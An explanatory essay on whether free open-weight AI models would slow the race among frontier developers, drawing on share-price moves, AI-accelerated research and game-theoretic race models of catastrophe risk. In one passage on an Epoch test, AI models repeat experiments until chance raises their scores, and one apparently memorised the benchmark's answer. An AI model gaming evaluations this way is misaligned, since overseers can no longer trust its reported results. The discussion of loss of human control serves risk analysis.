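Customers often buy a model as part of a bundle that includes software, computing, support and a contract. Taboga argues that an open model puts pressure on one part of this bundle, so companies that sell little else have the most to lose. Share price changes after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 broadly fit this argument. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, the Chinese AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax lost 35 and 17 percent of their value, respectively. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other businesses, each lost about 1 percent. Contracts that track the values of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5 and 2 percent, respectively.

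Taboga does not claim that Kimi K3 caused all these changes, because chip shares were falling at the time and the conflict between the US and Iran had flared up again. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 6.5 percent despite having one of the widest ranges of other products. But the two companies with the heaviest losses also release open weights. Like a new generic, a new open model may take more business from other cheap suppliers than from the original seller.

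## Would lower profits slow a race run for more than product sales?

Sun developed servers and Pfizer developed pills to sell. An AI developer can also use a new model in its own research, so the model may be worth training even if a free rival forces its price down to cost. Governments and investors may fund AI for reasons that have little to do with current sales. If a developer hurries and causes a disaster, people who never bought its product could suffer too.

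### A product that helps to build its successor

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, the company's Claude AI models were writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were running AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

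If better AI speeds up research, a small lead in ability can grow. Gan's model assumes that AI research becomes ten times as productive over the period it covers. A laboratory at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway up the model's capability scale and three more to reach the top. A rival on the same path three months behind would be halfway up when the leader finished. It would still be three months behind, but the difference in ability would be much larger than at the start. The lead in time could also lengthen if the leader used its advantage to win customers and buy more chips.

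An AI model may help its developer build the next one, whereas a cholesterol pill doesn't help chemists find the next drug, so drugs and browsers offer no close parallel. In the bottom row of the worked example, the incumbent gains only 20 from research that costs 50. If the new product also saved the company 40 on developing its successor, the gain would be 60 and the research would be worthwhile. But the company could use a free model for research too, so the 40 should include only what its own model saves beyond what the free one would.

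How much AI speeds up research depends on the task. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used one of two Claude models to speed up a training program. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

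AI has been much less successful at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch compared their results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, so people had to check their work. The newer GPT-6 Astra did better, but probably because it had memorized details of the human method.

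These findings are compatible because AI does best when someone has already chosen the goal and how to measure success. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from this kind of routine work rather than from rare new ideas. But it found that reviewing code had become a bottleneck, and acknowledged that its engineers' eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated their productivity. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents could finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involved in running models.

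AI research tools are therefore a reason to expect leads to matter more than they did in earlier cases, though there is little sign yet that leads grow without limit. If they did, open-weight models should be falling further behind released closed models, but that lag has not steadily increased.

### Using a model without selling it

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely, and some want to keep future ones for internal use or stop training them. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing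 so harms its own interests.

A free rival can lower prices only for the things a company sells. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a model can produce valuable results before it has any customers. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their best models internal and offer outsiders products built with them, for example in science or business.

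Cheap open-weight models could encourage this secrecy. If competitors copy a released model within months, its developer may gain more by using it privately for longer. This is only a possibility, because the employees said models were held back for safety, not because of price.

A company that sells less may also have more chips available for research. OpenAI showed how easily it can reassign chips in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra models. The chips assigned to one kind of Astra training fell by 59 percent in a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing. Falling sales might therefore reduce a developer's orders for new chips well before they reduced its research on existing ones.

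### Who pays when sales fall?

A government that wants its own AI industry for strategic or military reasons may keep funding it when prices fall. According to Taboga, China's central and local governments support AI companies with state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers for computing, data and AI services. This support could sustain both the free models and the race after commercial profits disappear. Such support would have mattered less for Linux because its corporate sponsors had profitable businesses of their own.

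Investors also pay for profits that a company has not yet earned. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Cloutier and colleagues later put its annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, which makes the valuation about 15 times revenue. A developer with such backing can keep spending through a bad year, as Sun did with its cash. But investors would pay much less for the developer's shares if they came to believe that free models would permanently take its profits.

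Sales also help pay for AI development. In 2026, Willison mentioned strong rumours that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter. If the rumours were right, sales covered all the costs in that quarter's accounts, including research. One rumoured quarter at one company does not establish how much of its computing the industry funds from sales. Still, a developer that relies on sales to buy chips would be vulnerable to a free rival in much the same way as Nokia was.

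Automation could strengthen this link between sales and research. OpenAI expects that as agents do more of the work, computing may limit progress more. Research would then depend less on a small group of talented people and more on chips, which a company with falling revenue would struggle to buy.

The release of DeepSeek R1 did not properly test this argument, because the closed developers' business was still growing, as Microsoft's was in the early years of Linux. Demand for computing did not fall after the release, according to Taboga, but the developers' continued spending does not show what they would do if their revenue collapsed.

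### When everyone shares the harm

A carelessly built browser mainly endangers its users, and regulators review a drug's trials before a company can sell it. An AI catastrophe, such as a loss of human control over an advanced system, could ruin every developer and harm the public. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026, but Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

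Gan's model shows why a laboratory might hurry even though it shares the danger. In the baseline scenario, if one of three equal laboratories delays by a month, it loses 0.25 percent of its expected value because it gets paid later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the commercial prize falls.

Its own research creates only a third of the industry's total hazard, so it counts only a third of the hazard that its path would add if every laboratory followed it. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the total hazard by at least

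3 · (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

This is the threshold from the formula introduced earlier, rounded to 8.3 percent. If a common rule delayed all three laboratories together, none would lose ground to a rival and the whole reduction in hazard would count. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction as small as 0.25 percent.

| Situation | Computing used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
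|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. That share depends on the order of the changes. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard its research adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

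The result also depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put 50 percent of their computing into capability research, then chose how strongly a head start affects the odds to match that figure, rather than estimating it from data. The contest therefore plays a large part in the threshold mostly because of that assumption.

The 75 percent probability of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and the average across the two orders of removal is 44 percent. If the starting probability is below about 12 percent, no head-start effect, however large, makes the laboratories choose the assumed 50 percent. The model is therefore better evidence that competition and shared harm reinforce each other than of how much each contributes.

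### Lower profits may not mean a smaller prize

In Gan's model, every surviving laboratory keeps some value, and the winner also receives a prize. Only the ratio between the two affects how fast the laboratories go. In the baseline, the prize is three times the value each laboratory keeps. The table applies Gan's formula to four ways free AI models might change these amounts. The last two cases are not among Gan's scenarios.

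| What free models reduce | Prize's share of final value | Required monthly fall in hazard | Computing used for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 8.3% | 50% |
| The prize, by two-thirds | 25% | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| The prize and each laboratory's other value, both by half | 50% | 8.3% | 50% |
| Each laboratory's other value only, by half | 67% | 10.8% | 95%, the maximum |

Shrinking only the winner's prize lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, which supports the argument that free models would calm the race. But if free models reduce everyone's profits by the same proportion, the laboratories race just as fast for less money. If free models hurt runners-up more than the winner, the laboratories race faster. This could happen if open-weight models replaced second-best closed models while the leader could still charge for abilities that nobody else offered.

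In Gan's model, computing capacity grows at a fixed rate whatever the laboratories earn, and revenue from customers does not affect their decisions. The model therefore cannot show whether falling sales would leave a developer unable to pay for its next training run.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also found that what matters is how strongly capability affects profit. In their model, two firms choose how quickly to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible when AI capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If the two firms are level and AI is no more advanced than safety knowledge allows, matching the pace of safety is at least as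 profitable for both as racing when

hazard ≥ (1 − g)·(α − β)

for a hazard that stays constant once capability gets ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04. A hazard of 0.02 is then enough to make restraint worthwhile for the pair. If free models halved the growth in profit from better AI, a hazard of 0.01 would be enough. Halving the profits themselves at every level of capability would change nothing.

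Restraint that benefits both firms can still fail, because either may gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the hazard is low. When the hazard is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and when it is high, racing by both firms cannot last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because one can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Open weights reveal what a developer has published but offer little reassurance about stronger models it may have kept private.

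Industry leaders have described the same problem. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would mainly change who was ahead. In Gan's scenario, one laboratory that slows to the common pace achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule for everyone would. Low profits would not remove this fear of a rival unless they also reduced what the rival could gain.

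### Sharing could calm rivals or create more of them

Open models might directly reduce a developer's fear of another company's monopoly, because the developer could expect to get similar technology soon afterwards. In Gan's ideal case of immediate publication, the contest disappears and the laboratories also share a single frontier. Each one's research then affects the hazard and the arrival date for all of them, so each gives the danger the weight it would have under a common rule. The race therefore lasts 69 months, rather than the 55 it would last if only the contest were removed.

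Today's releases fall well short of this ideal, but they may still ease the fear of being permanently shut out, because a company that loses the race can use a nearly equal model a few months later. This is less reassuring if the winner can use those months to develop something much better.

Released models can also bring in more competitors. A new company can adapt published weights or use an open model as a research assistant, much as Chromium let companies launch browsers without writing an engine. The company would still need a great deal of computing to reach the frontier. In Gan's baseline, each laboratory would put 11 percent of its computing into capability research if there were two laboratories, 50 percent if there were three, and 95 percent if there were four. The probability of catastrophe would rise from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent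 with four.

A smaller prize could offset the effect of an additional competitor. Under Gan's formula, when a fourth laboratory joins, the prize has to shrink by about 37 percent to keep the threshold for delay at 8.3 percent. If free models reduced the prize by less than that while helping one more company reach the frontier, they would speed up the race. This calculation assumes that each laboratory's share of the total hazard falls as more join.
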